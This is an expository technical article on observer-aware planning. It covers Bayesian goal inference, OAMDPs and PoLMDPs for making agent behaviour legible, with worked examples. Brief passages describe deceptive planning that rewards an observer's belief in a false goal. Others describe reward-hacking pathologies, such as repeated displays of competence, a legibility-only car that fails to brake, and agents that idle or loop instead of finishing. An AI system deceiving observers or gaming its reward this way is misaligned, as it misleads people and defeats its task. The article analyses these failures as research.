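# Legibility and predictability objectives in Markov decision process planning

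## Markov decision processes and an observer who infers goals

Planning algorithms normally score an agent only on its task, for example by how soon a robot arrives and how much energy it uses. When people watch the agent and have to act around it, how its behaviour looks to them also matters. *A Unifying Framework for Observer-Aware Planning and its Complexity* (Miura and Zilberstein, 2021) gives the example of a self-driving car approaching a crosswalk. Braking late saves a little time, but a pedestrian who sees the car approaching at speed may not feel safe. Braking early shows the pedestrian that the car is going to stop. A planner will favour early braking only if its objective includes a term for what the pedestrian believes.

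Researchers in robotics and automated planning have proposed several such terms, three of which recur. Legibility is how well an observer can infer the agent's true goal from its behaviour. Predictability is how well the observer can guess the agent's coming actions. Explicability is how well the behaviour matches what the observer expects of a purposeful agent. An agent can gain one of these properties by giving up another. Explaining how requires a model of how the agent chooses and a model of how the observer reasons back from those choices.

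### How the agent chooses

The usual model of the agent's task is a Markov decision process (MDP). It consists of:

- a set of states s, for instance the positions a robot can occupy;
- a set of actions a;
- transition probabilities T(s′ | s, a), the chance of landing in state s′ after taking action a in state s;
- a reward r(s, a) for taking action a in state s, negative where the action has a cost;
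- a discount factor γ, which multiplies a reward t steps away by γ^t, so that distant rewards count for less.

"Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action, whatever happened earlier. A policy π fixes what the agent does in each state, either by naming one action or by giving each action a probability. The value of a policy from state s is the expected discounted sum of rewards that it earns:

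V^π(s) = E[ Σₜ γ^t Rₜ | S₀ = s ]

Write V* for the value of the best policy. The quantity that matters most below is the optimal action value,

Q*(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ Σ T(s′ | s, a) V*(s′), with the sum over all next states s′.

Q*(s, a) is the expected discounted reward if the agent takes action a in state s and acts optimally afterwards. An optimal policy takes the action with the highest Q* in each state. Dynamic programming computes Q* in polynomial time, as Faria, Melo and Paiva (2022) note in *Guess what I'm doing*. In tasks that end once the agent reaches its goal, the discount factor γ can be set to 1. If each step has a cost and there are no other rewards, −Q* is then the expected total cost of reaching the goal, including the first step.

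### How the observer reasons back

The observer sees the states and actions but not the reward, so must infer the agent's goal. The standard account of how people do this comes from psychology. Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2009), in *Action understanding as inverse planning*, proposed that people run a planner in reverse. For each possible goal g, the observer estimates how likely an agent with that goal would be to take the action just observed.

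The imagined agent has to be a little unreliable. If it always took the best action, a single misstep would rule out every goal at once. Baker and colleagues therefore gave it a softmax policy, which Miura and Zilberstein write as

π(a | s, g) ∝ exp( β Q*(s, a | g) ).

Better actions get more probability, and worse ones get some. The parameter β sets how rational the observer takes the agent to be. At β = 0 all actions are equally likely, and as β grows the policy closes in on the best one. Bayes' rule then turns the observer's prior belief about the goal into a new one:

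P(g | s, a) ∝ π(a | s, g) P(g).

After the next action, the observer applies the rule again, using the new belief as the prior. If actions have uncertain effects, the observer also multiplies by the transition probability, which cancels when it is the same for every goal. The agent's type is the literature's term for a hidden feature that the observer tries to infer, and the goal is the most common example. The observer can also predict the agent's behaviour by averaging the softmax policies for the different goals, weighting each by the current belief in that goal.

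### A small example

In this example, a robot is trying to reach goal A, and its first move can be straight, left or right. An observer knows that the robot is heading for either A or B and gives each a probability of 0.5. The two goals mirror each other. Straight is the best first move for both, left suits A better than B, and right suits B better than A. The table gives the Q* values and the quantities derived from them at β = 1.

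| First move | Q* for goal A | Q* for goal B | Probability if the goal is A | Probability if the goal is B | Belief in A afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight | −4 | −4 | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.50 |
| Left | −5 | −7 | 0.26 | 0.035 | 0.88 |
| Right | −7 | −5 | 0.035 | 0.26 | 0.12 |

A robot with goal A moves left with probability e⁻⁵ / (e⁻⁴ + e⁻⁵ + e⁻⁷), or 0.26. For a robot with goal B, the probability is e⁻⁷ / (e⁻⁴ + e⁻⁷ + e⁻⁵), or 0.035. The priors are equal, so they cancel, and seeing the robot move left raises the observer's belief in goal A to 0.26 / (0.26 + 0.035), or 0.88.

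Going straight is the lowest-cost way to A, but it gives the observer no information about the goal, because a robot bound for B would go straight just as often. Going left raises the cost of reaching A by one unit, from 4 to 5, but would raise the cost of reaching B by three, so it is strong evidence for A. In this symmetric case, the observer's belief in A after a left move is 1 / (1 + e^(−2β)), where the 2 is the difference between the two added costs. This belief is 0.73 for an observer who thinks the robot sloppy (β = 0.5) and 0.98 for one who thinks it careful (β = 2). An observer who thinks the robot careful is also more surprised by the move, because the probability that a robot bound for A goes left falls from 0.26 at β = 1 to 0.12 at β = 2.

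### Whether people reason this way

Baker and colleagues tested their rule against people's judgments. In the first experiment, 16 participants watched animated dots, presented to them as intelligent aliens, move across a grid with three marked goals and a wall. When the animation paused partway, they rated how likely each goal was. The rule's predictions correlated with the average ratings at 0.82 in a version where the alien has one fixed goal and at 0.97 in a version where it may change goals on the way.

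That second figure is high, but a much simpler rule that uses only the latest move reached 0.96. The two rules give nearly the same answer on most paths, so the high correlation alone is weak evidence that people perform anything like full Bayesian inference. A few trials in which the wall had a gap distinguish the two rules more clearly. In these, the alien walked around the wall when it could have gone through, and its next moves fitted goals A and B equally well. The latest-move rule rated the two goals about equal, but participants rated A nearly twice as likely as B, evidently because an alien bound for B would have used the gap. The left move in the example relies on the same kind of inference, in which the observer learns about the goal from the more efficient route that the agent passed up.

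The experiments give less support for using a single observer model, meaning a planner's assumption about how the observer turns observed behaviour into beliefs, because the best version of the rule changed with the task. When 23 participants had to predict which of two new paths an alien would take, a version with subgoals (stops on the way to the final goal) correlated at 0.96 with their answers. The correlation was 0.54 for the version with changing goals, which had performed very well in the first experiment, and about zero for the version with one fixed goal. The best-fitting β ranged from 0.5 to 5 across models and experiments. The groups were small, the mazes were simple, and the ratings were averaged over participants, so the fit for any one person could be much worse.

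### From robot arms to task plans

Baker and colleagues studied observers. Work on choosing behaviour for an observer's sake came from robotics, where researchers had often treated legible motion as a by-product of predictable motion. Dragan, Lee and Srinivasa (2013), in *Legibility and Predictability of Robot Motion*, distinguished the two by whether the observer infers the motion from the goal or the goal from the motion. Motion is predictable if it matches what an observer who knows the goal expects, and legible if an observer who does not know the goal can infer it from the first part of the movement. When a robot arm reaches for one of two neighbouring cups, the direct path is predictable, while a path that swings out to the side, away from the other cup, is legible.

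Their observer compares the costs of whole paths, where the observer of Baker and colleagues weighs one action at a time. In the form that Faria and colleagues give, the probability of a piece of movement, given goal g, is

exp( −cost so far − cost of the best way on to g ) / exp( −cost of the best way to g from the start ).

That is e to the power of minus the extra cost. In the running example, a left move has an extra cost of 1 if the goal is A and 3 if it is B, so belief in A becomes e⁻¹ / (e⁻¹ + e⁻³), again 0.88. The two rules agree here only because the softmax probabilities for A and B have the same denominator. The rules can differ when the goals are less symmetric.

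To model predictability, Dragan and colleagues assumed that the more efficient a path is, the more an observer expects it. An observer who knows that the robot wants A expects it to go straight with probability 0.71 and left with probability 0.26. The left move is therefore less predictable, although it is more legible. Dragan and colleagues confirmed experimentally that the two properties can conflict.

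Explicability arose in task planning, where a plan is a sequence of steps such as fetching, loading and observing. In *Plan Explicability and Predictability for Robot Task Planning*, Zhang, Sreedharan and colleagues (2015) describe a robot told to darken a room. It could adjust the blinds, switch off the lights or break the bulbs. Breaking the bulbs might take the least effort for a robot that cannot easily move about, but someone unaware of that difficulty would be baffled. The human knows the goal, but their model of the robot differs from the robot's model of itself. Zhang and colleagues want the robot to weigh the cost of its plan against the plan's distance from what the human expects.

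Researchers took some time to agree on terms. Zhang and colleagues use "predictability" for how easily a person can guess the next task in a plan, and note that it is analogous to legibility in the work on robot arms. Chakraborti, Kulkarni and colleagues (2019), in *Explicability?*, complained of "overlapping, and sometimes conflicting, semantics" and proposed a division that later work largely keeps, in which legibility reduces doubt about the agent's goal, while explicability and predictability take the goal as known and concern the plan.

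Their grid examples show that explicability and predictability can occur separately. If two routes to the goal are equally short, an observer who expects a shortest route finds either one explicable, but cannot predict which the agent will take until the routes diverge. If the agent instead steps onto a long detour with no turnings, the observer can predict every remaining step but still has no idea why the agent went that way. The textbook *Explainable Human-AI Interaction* (2024) similarly requires predictable behaviour to reduce the number of ways the observer thinks the plan could continue, while an explicable plan only has to be one that the observer expects.

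*A Bayesian Account of Measures of Interpretability in Human-AI Interaction* (2020) points out another difference between legibility and explicability. Legible behaviour must lead the observer to the truth about the agent, while explicable behaviour only has to fit some model the observer has, even a wrong one.

### The price of a detour and the observer it assumes

In the example, the robot gives up one unit of task return, the expected sum of the original task's rewards, to move the observer's belief from 0.50 to 0.88. Whether this tradeoff is good depends on what the observer does with the information, which the MDP does not model. Someone has to decide how much task return to give up for a correct belief. The first question about legibility, predictability and explicability as planning objectives is therefore how much they reduce task performance and how the observer benefits.

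Second, the real observer may not reason as the planner assumes. The figure of 0.88 depends on the observer model. If the person watching has a slightly wrong map and thinks left is a reasonable way to B, with a Q* of −5 instead of the true −7, the same calculation gives a belief in A of only 0.55. The robot has then given up one unit of reward for almost no gain in legibility.

A more basic problem is that the observer in the example can only conclude "A" or "B". The robot could also have a fourth move, an absurd loop that brings the total cost to 15 if the goal is A and 17 if it is B. Bayes' rule would again put the belief in A at 0.88, because only the difference between the two costs matters. A person would more likely conclude that the robot had broken down. *A Unifying Bayesian Formulation of Measures of Interpretability in Human-AI* (2021) traces this to the earlier work on legibility,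 which assumed zero prior probability that the agent fits none of the observer's models.

There is early evidence that real observers consider this possibility. *Generating Legible Motion* (Dragan and Srinivasa, 2013) optimised robot movements for legibility, limited how far they could stray from what observers would expect, and tested the results on novice users. Legibility rose as the model predicted within the limit, but beyond it the users found the movement confusing and became less confident that they knew what the robot was trying to do.

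## Rewarding an agent for what an observer believes

In the running example, a robot rewarded only for its task goes straight, because the observer's belief doesn't affect its reward. The most direct way to make the robot legible is to make its reward depend on that belief. Miura and Zilberstein (2021) do this with the observer-aware Markov decision process (OAMDP). Their definition is general enough to cover legibility, explicability, deception and displays of competence, and a designer switches between these mainly by changing the reward.

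### The definition

An OAMDP is a tuple ⟨S, A, T, γ, ι, Θ, B, R⟩. The first five parts are an ordinary MDP without its reward: the states S, the actions A, the transition probabilities T, the discount factor γ and the initial state ι. The other three bring in the observer:

- Θ is a finite set of types, such as the goals, intentions or capabilities that the agent might have.
- B : H* → Δ(Θ) is the belief function. H* is the set of all finite histories, where a history lists the states and actions so far, and Δ(Θ) is the set of probability distributions over types. For each history, B gives the belief that the planner assumes the observer holds.
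- R(s, a, b) is the reward for taking action a in state s while the observer holds belief b.

The agent looks for the policy that maximises

E[ Σₜ γ^t R(Sₜ, Aₜ, B(Hₜ)) | S₀ = ι ],

where Hₜ is the history up to step t and the sum runs to a fixed planning horizon. The agent's true type is not in the tuple. It enters because the designer writes R with that type in mind, for example by rewarding belief in goal A.

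R can include the original task reward as well. Miura and Zilberstein (2024), in *Observer-Aware Planning with Implicit and Explicit Communication*, use a weighted average, λ times a task reward plus (1 − λ) times a reward for the belief. Dividing by λ does not change which policy is best, so for any λ above zero this amounts to

R(s, a, b) = r(s, a) + w R_b(b), with w = (1 − λ)/λ.

Here R_b is the belief reward, and the observer weight w sets how much the observer term counts relative to the task. When w = 0, the problem reduces to an ordinary MDP.

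### From behaviour to belief

B can be any function from histories to beliefs, including the comparison of path costs that Dragan and Srinivasa used for robot arms. An arbitrary function is hard to plan with, though, because the number of possible histories grows exponentially with their length. Miura and Zilberstein therefore concentrate on an observer who follows Bayes' rule:

P(θ | h′) ∝ P̂(s′, a | s, θ) P(θ | h),

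where h′ is the history h extended by the action a and the next state s′. The hat marks a probability in the observer's head, which need not match how the agent really behaves. In their examples they use the rule from Baker and colleagues, so P̂ is the softmax probability of the action multiplied by the probability that the action leads to s′.

If the observer sees the action, the update works as in the running example, with the second of these probabilities as an extra factor.

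Suppose the floor in the running example is slippery but the Q* values are unchanged. A robot that tries to go left ends up on the left with probability 0.85 and in the middle with probability 0.15, and the right move mirrors this. A robot that tries to go straight slides to each side with probability 0.15. An observer who sees the robot try to go left multiplies 0.26 (for goal A) and 0.035 (for goal B) by the same probability of landing where it did. That factor cancels, so the observer's belief in A is 0.88 wherever the robot lands.

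If the observer sees only where the robot ends up, every action that could have taken it there counts:

P(θ | h′) ∝ Σₐ T̂(s′ | s, a, θ) π̂(a | s, θ) P(θ | h).

When the robot lands on the left, the likelihood is 0.85 × 0.26 + 0.15 × 0.71, or about 0.33, for goal A and 0.85 × 0.035 + 0.15 × 0.71, or about 0.14, for goal B. Belief in A rises only to 0.71, because the robot might have been trying to go straight. If the robot tries to go left and slides into the middle, the belief stays at 0.50. Trying to go left therefore gives up as much task return as before but raises the belief in A by less.

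The parameter β multiplies Q*, so what the observer infers depends on the units of the reward. Doubling every cost has the same effect on the observer as doubling β. Miura and Zilberstein set β to 1 in most of their problems but to 0.25 in their crosswalk problem, where a collision costs 1,000 and the action values differ much more.

### How to score a belief

For legibility, the target belief b* puts probability 1 on the true type θ*. The agent's reward is minus the distance between the observer's belief and this target. The first distance that Miura and Zilberstein propose is Euclidean:

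R_b(b) = −√( Σ_θ (b(θ) − b*(θ))² ).

With two possible goals, this reduces to −√2 (1 − b(θ*)). The reward is −0.71 when the observer gives A a probability of 0.50, and −0.17 when that probability is 0.88.

Their alternative is the negative Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another:

D(p‖q) = Σ_θ p(θ) log( p(θ) / q(θ) ).

KL divergence is not symmetric, and only one order of its arguments gives a usable reward. If the target belief b* comes first, every term except the one for the true goal θ* is zero, so D(b*‖b) = −log b(θ*). The reward is then log b(θ*), which is finite as long as the observer gives the true goal some probability. If the observer's belief b comes first, D(b‖b*) divides by zero for every wrong goal that the observer still considers possible. The reward is then minus infinity until the observer is certain of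 the true goal, so it can't be used to distinguish good policies from bad ones.

The 2021 paper does not specify the order of the arguments in the KL divergence. *Maximizing Plan Legibility in Stochastic Environments* (Miura and Zilberstein, 2020) defines the reward as −dist(b′, b*), with the belief first, and lists KL divergence among the possible distances. Taken literally, KL divergence in that order is infinite. This does not affect the results of either paper, because the experiments in both use Euclidean distance. The 2024 paper offers total variation distance in place of KL divergence. For a target of this kind, total variation distance is 1 − b(θ*).

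The choice between the Euclidean and the logarithmic reward still matters. The table shows how much a left move adds to the belief reward in the running example, compared with going straight, for three starting beliefs.

| Belief in A before | Belief in A after a left move | Gain, Euclidean reward | Gain, logarithmic reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.07 | 0.08 | 1.94 |
| 0.50 | 0.88 | 0.54 | 0.57 |
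| 0.99 | 0.999 | 0.01 | 0.01 |

The left move reduces task return by one unit. Suppose the robot collects the belief reward only once, after its first move. If the observer starts at even odds, the robot should go left when w is above about 1.9 under the Euclidean reward and about 1.8 under the logarithmic one. If the observer is badly mistaken and starts at 0.01, these thresholds become about 12 and 0.5. A designer who is most concerned about confidently wrong observers therefore has reason to prefer the logarithmic reward.

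With more than two goals, Euclidean distance also depends on how the observer's belief is divided among the wrong goals. Suppose the observer gives the true goal a probability of 0.5. If the other 0.5 is all on one rival, the distance is 0.71, but if it is spread evenly over five rivals, the distance is 0.55. The agent can therefore earn reward by spreading the observer's belief over more wrong goals, without making the true goal seem any more likely. Total variation and the logarithm depend only on b(θ*), so they do not have this problem.

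In a full OAMDP, the agent collects the belief reward at every step, so early evidence improves the reward for longer, even though Bayes' rule gives the same final belief whatever order the evidence comes in. The work on robot arms likewise emphasized the first part of the movement.

The same planner produces deceptive behavior if it rewards the agent for the observer's belief in a false goal or for the observer's uncertainty. Miura and Zilberstein warn that the belief function B then needs more thought, since an observer who suspects deception may conclude the opposite of what the agent intended.

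### The maze and the blocks

The first example is a maze from Baker and colleagues' experiments. The agent can stay where it is or move in any of eight compass directions, and a move veers left with probability 0.15 and right with probability 0.15. Each move incurs a penalty proportional to its length. The agent's goal is A, the alternative is B, and the reward is purely for legibility.

The agent first detours south, which suggests that it is not going to B. At β = 1, the observer expects an agent bound for A to go south with probability about 0.08, against 0.05 for one bound for B. An observer who started from equal priors and saw this action would raise its belief in A to about 0.62. In this problem, however, the observer sees only positions, and its belief in A is only slightly ahead after the first step. It needs several more steps to tell the goals apart.

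Both of those probabilities are low. An agent that picked one of the nine actions at random would go south with probability 0.11, so the detour fits a random agent better than an agent with either goal. An observer who can only choose between A and B cannot notice this. When Miura and Zilberstein add a random agent to the list of types and also reward explicability, the detour gets smaller.

In the second example, the agent wants to stack blocks to spell "ARMS", and the observer thinks it may be spelling "RAMS". Every action costs 1. Picking up a block always works, but putting one down fails with probability 0.1, in which case the block falls on the table.

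The most efficient plan starts by unstacking the S. A robot building "RAMS" would do the same, so the observer learns nothing from it. The most legible policy starts by stacking the R on the A, after which "RAMS" would take more work to finish than "ARMS". Like the left move in the running example, this action is legible because it would be a bigger mistake for the other goal. The observer sees actions in this problem, so a failed attempt to stack the R changes the observer's belief as much as a successful one.

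A variant of the blocks problem shows how this kind of reward can go wrong. The R has an odd shape, and the observer is unsure whether the agent can handle it. The action cost of picking it up is 3 instead of 1 for an incapable agent. An agent rewarded for being thought capable will pick up the R and put it down just to demonstrate its ability. Miura and Zilberstein note that, without a term for explicability, it may keep doing this. Each repetition adds a little more evidence of its ability, and the belief reward doesn't account for whether the observer has seen enough or would find the display bizarre.

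All these agents communicate by acting inefficiently, which may be unnecessary if they can tell the observer directly. The 2024 extension lets the agent send messages alongside its ordinary actions. Miura and Zilberstein assume that an agent sends a true message with probability 0.4, a false one with probability 0.1 and no message otherwise, and the observer updates its beliefs on a message as on any other action.

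If the robot in the running example could signal "A" under these assumptions, the signal alone would raise the observer's belief in A from 0.50 to 0.4 / (0.4 + 0.1), or 0.80. Adding the left move would raise it to 0.97. In the modellers' maze experiments, a message carries a penalty of at most 0.25. At 0.25, the signal would have most of the left move's effect on belief for a quarter of the penalty, so a detour makes most sense where the agent has no good signal or the observer has little reason to trust one. The modellers chose the probabilities of 0.4 and 0.1, and they leave checking the observer model against people to future user studies.

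### Putting the belief into the state

Standard MDP methods such as value iteration cannot solve an OAMDP directly, because they need a reward that depends only on the current state and action. Suppose the left and straight routes to A meet again at a junction, and the observer learns nothing more on the way. At the junction, the observer's belief is 0.88 if the robot came by the left route and 0.50 if it came straight. The same action in the same state can therefore earn different rewards, depending on the robot's history.

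For a Bayesian observer there is a neat way around this. The next belief depends only on the present belief and the latest step, so the planner can forget the rest of the history if it treats the belief as part of the state. Miura and Zilberstein had already done this in their 2020 paper, whose "legible MDP" is the direct ancestor of the OAMDP. It consists of:

- states ⟨s, b⟩, each of which pairs a state of the original MDP with a belief;
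- the original actions;
- transitions in which s′ follows the true dynamics and b′ is the Bayesian update of b, with no other belief possible;
- the reward −dist(b′, b*);
- a separate discount factor for legibility;
- a start at the original initial state and the observer's prior.

This is again an ordinary MDP, but a very large one, because beliefs are continuous and the agent's actions keep producing new ones. In *Approximation Algorithms for Observer Aware MDPs*, Miura, Buffet and Zilberstein (2024) make it manageable by rounding beliefs to a regular grid. Faria and colleagues object that methods extending legibility beyond robot motion either cannot handle uncertainty or take too much computation.

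The best policy in a legible MDP depends on what the observer already believes. In the running example with the Euclidean reward and w = 3, a robot that collects the belief reward once should go left when the observer's belief is 0.50 and straight when it is 0.99. In the second case, going left would give up a full unit of reward to tell the observer something they already know.

Miura and Zilberstein also remark that a maximally legible policy in this model can be arbitrarily worse at the task than an optimal one. The model's reward contains no task reward, and when the observer is nearly certain, the belief reward is close to zero almost whatever the agent does next, so the agent has little reason to finish the task.

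They give a more alarming example with two cars at an intersection. One is waiting to turn across the path of the other, whose driver does not intend to yield and can make that clear by accelerating. A planner that optimizes only for legibility may not stop the accelerating car, even when the car in front of it slows down.

Their remedy is to limit how much each action may cost. At every step, the agent may consider only actions whose Q* is within δ of the best available:

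| V*(s) − Q*(s, a) | ≤ δ.

In the running example, going left has a Q* of −5 and the best action's is −4, so the robot may go left if δ is at least 1. Going right would require a δ of at least 3. Miura and Zilberstein prefer this constraint to a limit on the total expected cost because the usual linear program for such a limit needs variables for every reachable state, and a legible MDP can have very many.

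The per-step limit does not bound the total loss, because small losses add up. With δ = 1 and a penalty of 1 per step, a robot could stand still forever without exceeding the limit, since each wasted step loses exactly 1. A designer who cares about the total has to limit the number of steps too, or put the task reward back into the objective.

Miura and Zilberstein returned to the subject with Cohen in *Maximizing Legibility in Stochastic Environments* (2021), which reports "initial empirical evidence" that people understand such behaviour better.

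### Why an OAMDP is not a POMDP

In an OAMDP, the agent knows the state and its own type, and its planner tracks the belief that the agent attributes to an observer. This closely resembles planning in a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), the standard model of an agent that cannot see the state it is in, except that the belief in a POMDP is the agent's own belief about the world.

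An agent in a POMDP cannot plan to become more confident that a particular hypothesis is true, because its belief after an observation, averaged over the observations it might get, equals its belief before. In an OAMDP, the agent's own actions are the observer's evidence. The observer expects a robot bound for A to go left 26% of the time, but a legible robot goes left every time, so it can raise the observer's belief that A is the goal from 0.50 to 0.88.

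Miura and Zilberstein show that a direct translation into a POMDP fails if it treats the type as a hidden part of the state, and the agent's action and next state as an observation with probability P̂(s′, a | s, θ). A POMDP requires the probabilities of the possible observations to sum to 1. Here they don't, because once the agent has taken a particular action and landed in a particular state, that pair is the only possible observation.

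Many POMDP solvers are also unsuitable. They represent the value of a belief as the maximum of several linear functions, which works because expected reward in a POMDP is linear in the belief. The Euclidean legibility reward is not linear in the belief with three or more types.

### What the model leaves out

The general model for a problem like this is the interactive POMDP, in which each agent keeps a belief about the world and about the other agents, including how they reason. It is notoriously hard to solve. Miura and Zilberstein show that an OAMDP is what remains of an interactive POMDP under five assumptions, each of which excludes something that matters in practice:

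1. The observer is passive and has only one action, which does nothing. This rules out a pedestrian who steps back when a car speeds up, or a teammate who uses what they have learned.
2. The agent knows the observer model. This rules out an agent that is unsure whether the observer thinks it careful or sloppy, or that finds out by watching the observer react.
3. The observer sees every state and every action. This rules out blind corners and people who look away.
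4. The agent sees every state. This rules out a robot with poor sensors that is unsure where it is.
5. The reward depends on the observer only through the belief. This rules out paying the agent for what the observer goes on to do.

Under these assumptions, the agent can always work out exactly what the observer believes, because it knows the observer's initial belief, how the observer reasons and everything the observer has seen. Miura and Zilberstein prove by induction that the agent never has more than one possible observer belief to consider, so it does not need a probability distribution over what the observer might believe.

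The third assumption is stricter than their own examples require, since the observer in the maze does not see actions. The argument seems to need only that the agent knows what the observer saw, which holds in the maze because the agent sees every position too. Uncertainty about the state is harder to accommodate, and *Observer-Aware Probabilistic Planning Under Partial Observability* (Lepers, Thomas and Buffet, 2025) extends the OAMDP in that direction.

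The first assumption is hard to reconcile with the reasons for wanting legibility. In the crosswalk problem, the pedestrian steps forward with probability 0.9 at each time step, whatever the car does. The car brakes early to convince the pedestrian that it is aware of them, but the pedestrian never acts on that belief. Miura and Zilberstein concede that the assumption is "not strictly true" but defend it by arguing that the car has to adapt to the pedestrian, not the reverse.

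That is reasonable for predicting where the pedestrian will be. However, the value of the pedestrian's belief can't be derived from the model, so the designer has to set it through w. An agent in a fuller multi-agent model could stop acting legibly if it found that doing so helped nobody, but an OAMDP agent with a high enough w will still take the detour.

The second assumption also simplifies how the observer reasons. The 2024 paper describes this in levels: the agent plans for an observer, who imagines an agent that is unaware of being watched. But a legible agent knows it is being watched. Suppose the observer in the running example knew that the robot always signals its goal by going left for A and right for B. After a left move, the observer's belief in A would be 1 instead of 0.88. A straight move, which the standard observer finds the most natural, would be inconsistent with both goals.

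## Scoring legibility one action at a time

A legible MDP is hard to solve because each of its states includes a belief. Faria and colleagues' policy legible Markov decision problem (PoLMDP) leaves the belief out and gives every action in every state a fixed legibility score. Any ordinary MDP solver can solve a PoLMDP, and in their simulations, computing a policy took less time than with the legible MDP.

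### The score

Suppose there are N possible goals, each with its own reward function and therefore its own optimal action values Q*(s, a | g). For an agent whose true goal is g, the PoLMDP replaces the task reward with

r_leg(s, a) = exp( β Q*(s, a | g) ) / Σ exp( β Q*(s, a | g′) ),

where the sum runs over all goals g′, including g. The score lies between 0 and 1, and it is high when the action is worth much more for the true goal than for the others. The planner solves N ordinary MDPs to get the action values, computes the scores, and then solves one more MDP with the scores as rewards.

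In the running example with β = 1, a robot bound for A scores 0.50 for going straight, 0.88 for going left and 0.12 for going right. Each score equals the observer's belief in A after that move, so going left is best if only the first move counts.

The PoLMDP has no observer weight. The task enters only through the action values inside the score, and any cost that is the same for every goal cancels out. The absurd loop scores 0.88, the same as the left move, although it costs 10 units more. Changing β does not help, because β sets how sharply the score separates the goals, not how much the task counts.

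Faria and colleagues derive the score from Bayes' rule. They want P(g | s, a), the probability that the goal is g given that the agent took action a in state s. This is proportional to P(s, a | g) P(g). They assume all goals are equally likely beforehand, so they drop P(g) and use the fraction above for P(s, a | g).

The label doesn't quite fit, because the probabilities of the possible actions given a goal should sum to 1, and the robot's three scores for goal A sum to 1.50. The scores of one action for the different goals do sum to 1, so the fraction is best read as a direct estimate of P(g | s, a) and judged by how good that estimate is.

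### Goals at different distances

The paper does not compare its score with the belief of a softmax observer, but the comparison takes only a few lines. That observer divides exp(β Q*) by a normaliser that sums over actions:

Z(s, g) = Σ exp( β Q*(s, a′ | g) ), with the sum over all actions a′.

With equal priors, the observer's belief after one action is

P(g | s, a) = [ exp( β Q*(s, a | g) ) / Z(s, g) ] / Σ [ exp( β Q*(s, a | g′) ) / Z(s, g′) ],

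again summing over goals g′. The PoLMDP score is the same expression without the Zs. The two agree for every goal only if Z is the same for every goal, as it is in the running example because A and B mirror each other.

If B were farther away, so that every Q* for B fell by 2, a robot bound for B would still choose each move with the same probability, because the probabilities depend only on the differences between its action values. The softmax observer's beliefs would therefore stay the same, but the scores would change.

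| First move | Softmax observer's belief in A, in both cases | PoLMDP score for A, goals equally far | PoLMDP score for A, B farther by 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.88 |
| Left | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0.98 |
| Right | 0.12 | 0.12 | 0.50 |

Going straight still gives the observer no information, yet it now scores 0.88. The left move's advantage over it shrinks from 0.38 to 0.10, so the robot gains much less by signaling. For a robot bound for B, even the clearest move, going right, scores only 0.50.

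Leaving out Z is equivalent to giving each goal a prior probability proportional to Z. In the changed example, the observer would have given A a probability of 0.88 before the robot moved. Some people may expect a robot to head for the nearest goal, but a designer should make that assumption about the observer deliberately, and it contradicts the equal priors in the derivation.

The score therefore rewards an agent partly for its position. *Teammates, Am I Clear?* (Faria, Melo and Paiva, 2025) shows a PoLMDP agent collecting one apple among several while staying as far as it can from the others. An agent designed to inform a softmax observer might do the same, so the picture doesn't establish that the reward for position causes this behavior.

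### Leaving out the past

Faria and colleagues justify ignoring history by arguing that each decision in an MDP is an independent event, because the probability of an action in a given state does not depend on earlier states and actions. This is true once the goal is known, but the observer doesn't know the goal, and the agent's earlier moves are evidence about it. Independence given the goal allows the observer to multiply the likelihoods of successive moves when applying Bayes' rule, but it doesn't justify discarding the earlier evidence.

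Suppose that A and B are equally far from the junction where the left and straight routes to A meet again, and that the next move is equally good for reaching either. A softmax observer who saw the robot go left still assigns A a probability of 0.88, but the PoLMDP scores the next move at 0.50 whichever route the robot took. People seem to keep using such earlier evidence, as Baker and colleagues' participants did in the trials where the wall had a gap.

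A better defence of the score comes from the path-cost observer that Dragan and colleagues assumed. In that observer's rule, the cost so far cancels if moves cost the same whatever the goal. When actions have certain effects and there is no discounting, the belief in g after action a is proportional to

exp( Q*(s, a | g) − V*(s₀ | g) ),

where s₀ is the starting state. If all goals are equally far from the start, the second term cancels too, and what remains is the PoLMDP score at β = 1. For this observer, the agent's present position already contains everything relevant about its past. The observer would also return to 0.50 at the junction, having forgotten the left move.

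This suggests correcting for goals at unequal distances by subtracting V*(s₀ | g) from each action value before computing the score. Going straight then scores 0.50 again when B is farther away, and going left scores 0.88. The subtracted number is fixed for each goal, so an ordinary MDP solver still works. Dividing by Z would also correct the scores and would match a softmax observer who sees only the latest move.

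Ignoring history is useful when an observer starts watching partway through. In a legible MDP, an agent stops signalling once it believes the observer is convinced, whereas a PoLMDP agent acts the same way whatever the observer has seen.

### Whether the agent finishes

Faria and colleagues relate their score to the legible MDP through the distance between the observer's belief and the truth. They measure this distance with total variation and contrast it with the KL divergence that Miura and Zilberstein propose. The choice affects how heavily a misleading move counts. In the running example, going left gains 0.38 over going straight under total variation, and going right loses 0.38. With the logarithmic reward, going left gains 0.57 and going right loses 1.43.

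In practice, the two models differ more in the belief they measure than in the distance they use, since one accumulates evidence and the other starts afresh at every step. The distance explains little because Miura and Zilberstein used Euclidean distance in their experiments, which with two goals is √2 times total variation.

Total variation distance here is 1 minus the belief in the true goal, so using its negative as the reward gives the PoLMDP score minus 1. Subtracting 1 from every reward doesn't change the best policy if the process never ends. If the process ends at the goal, however, the subtraction can determine whether the agent ever gets there, because positive rewards at every step give the agent a reason to keep going, while negative rewards give it a reason to finish.

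Suppose each step in the running example has a reward of −1, including a step spent standing still. After moving left, the robot is four steps from A and six from B. Standing still has an action value of −5 for A and −7 for B, so it scores 0.88. With a discount factor of 0.9, standing still forever gives a total score of 8.8. Walking to A scores at most 1 on each of four steps, for a discounted total of at most 3.4, and nothing afterwards if the episode ends there. The robot would score even higher by stopping just short of A and waiting.

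If the reward is the score minus 1, standing still forever gives a total reward of −1.2. Walking to A gives at least −0.4 if every move on the way scores at least 0.88, so the robot goes there.

Whether a PoLMDP agent has this incentive to delay depends on what happens at the goal. If the robot can stay at A and keep collecting scores close to 1, it has a strong incentive to go there. The paper does not specify whether reaching a goal ends the episode or what reward the agent receives in a goal state. Its agents have a "no-op" action, which lets them wait. In one of its tests, every trajectory lasts exactly 20 steps, which is consistent with agents staying at the goal and continuing to earn reward but does not prove that they do.

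Liu, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *Active Legibility in Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, also object that it is hard to guarantee that a PoLMDP agent reaches its goal. They illustrate the general danger with a chain of four states. The agent earns 100 for the last transition, and the designer adds 2 for each earlier one to encourage progress. An agent with unlimited time can earn more by circling among the early states than by finishing.

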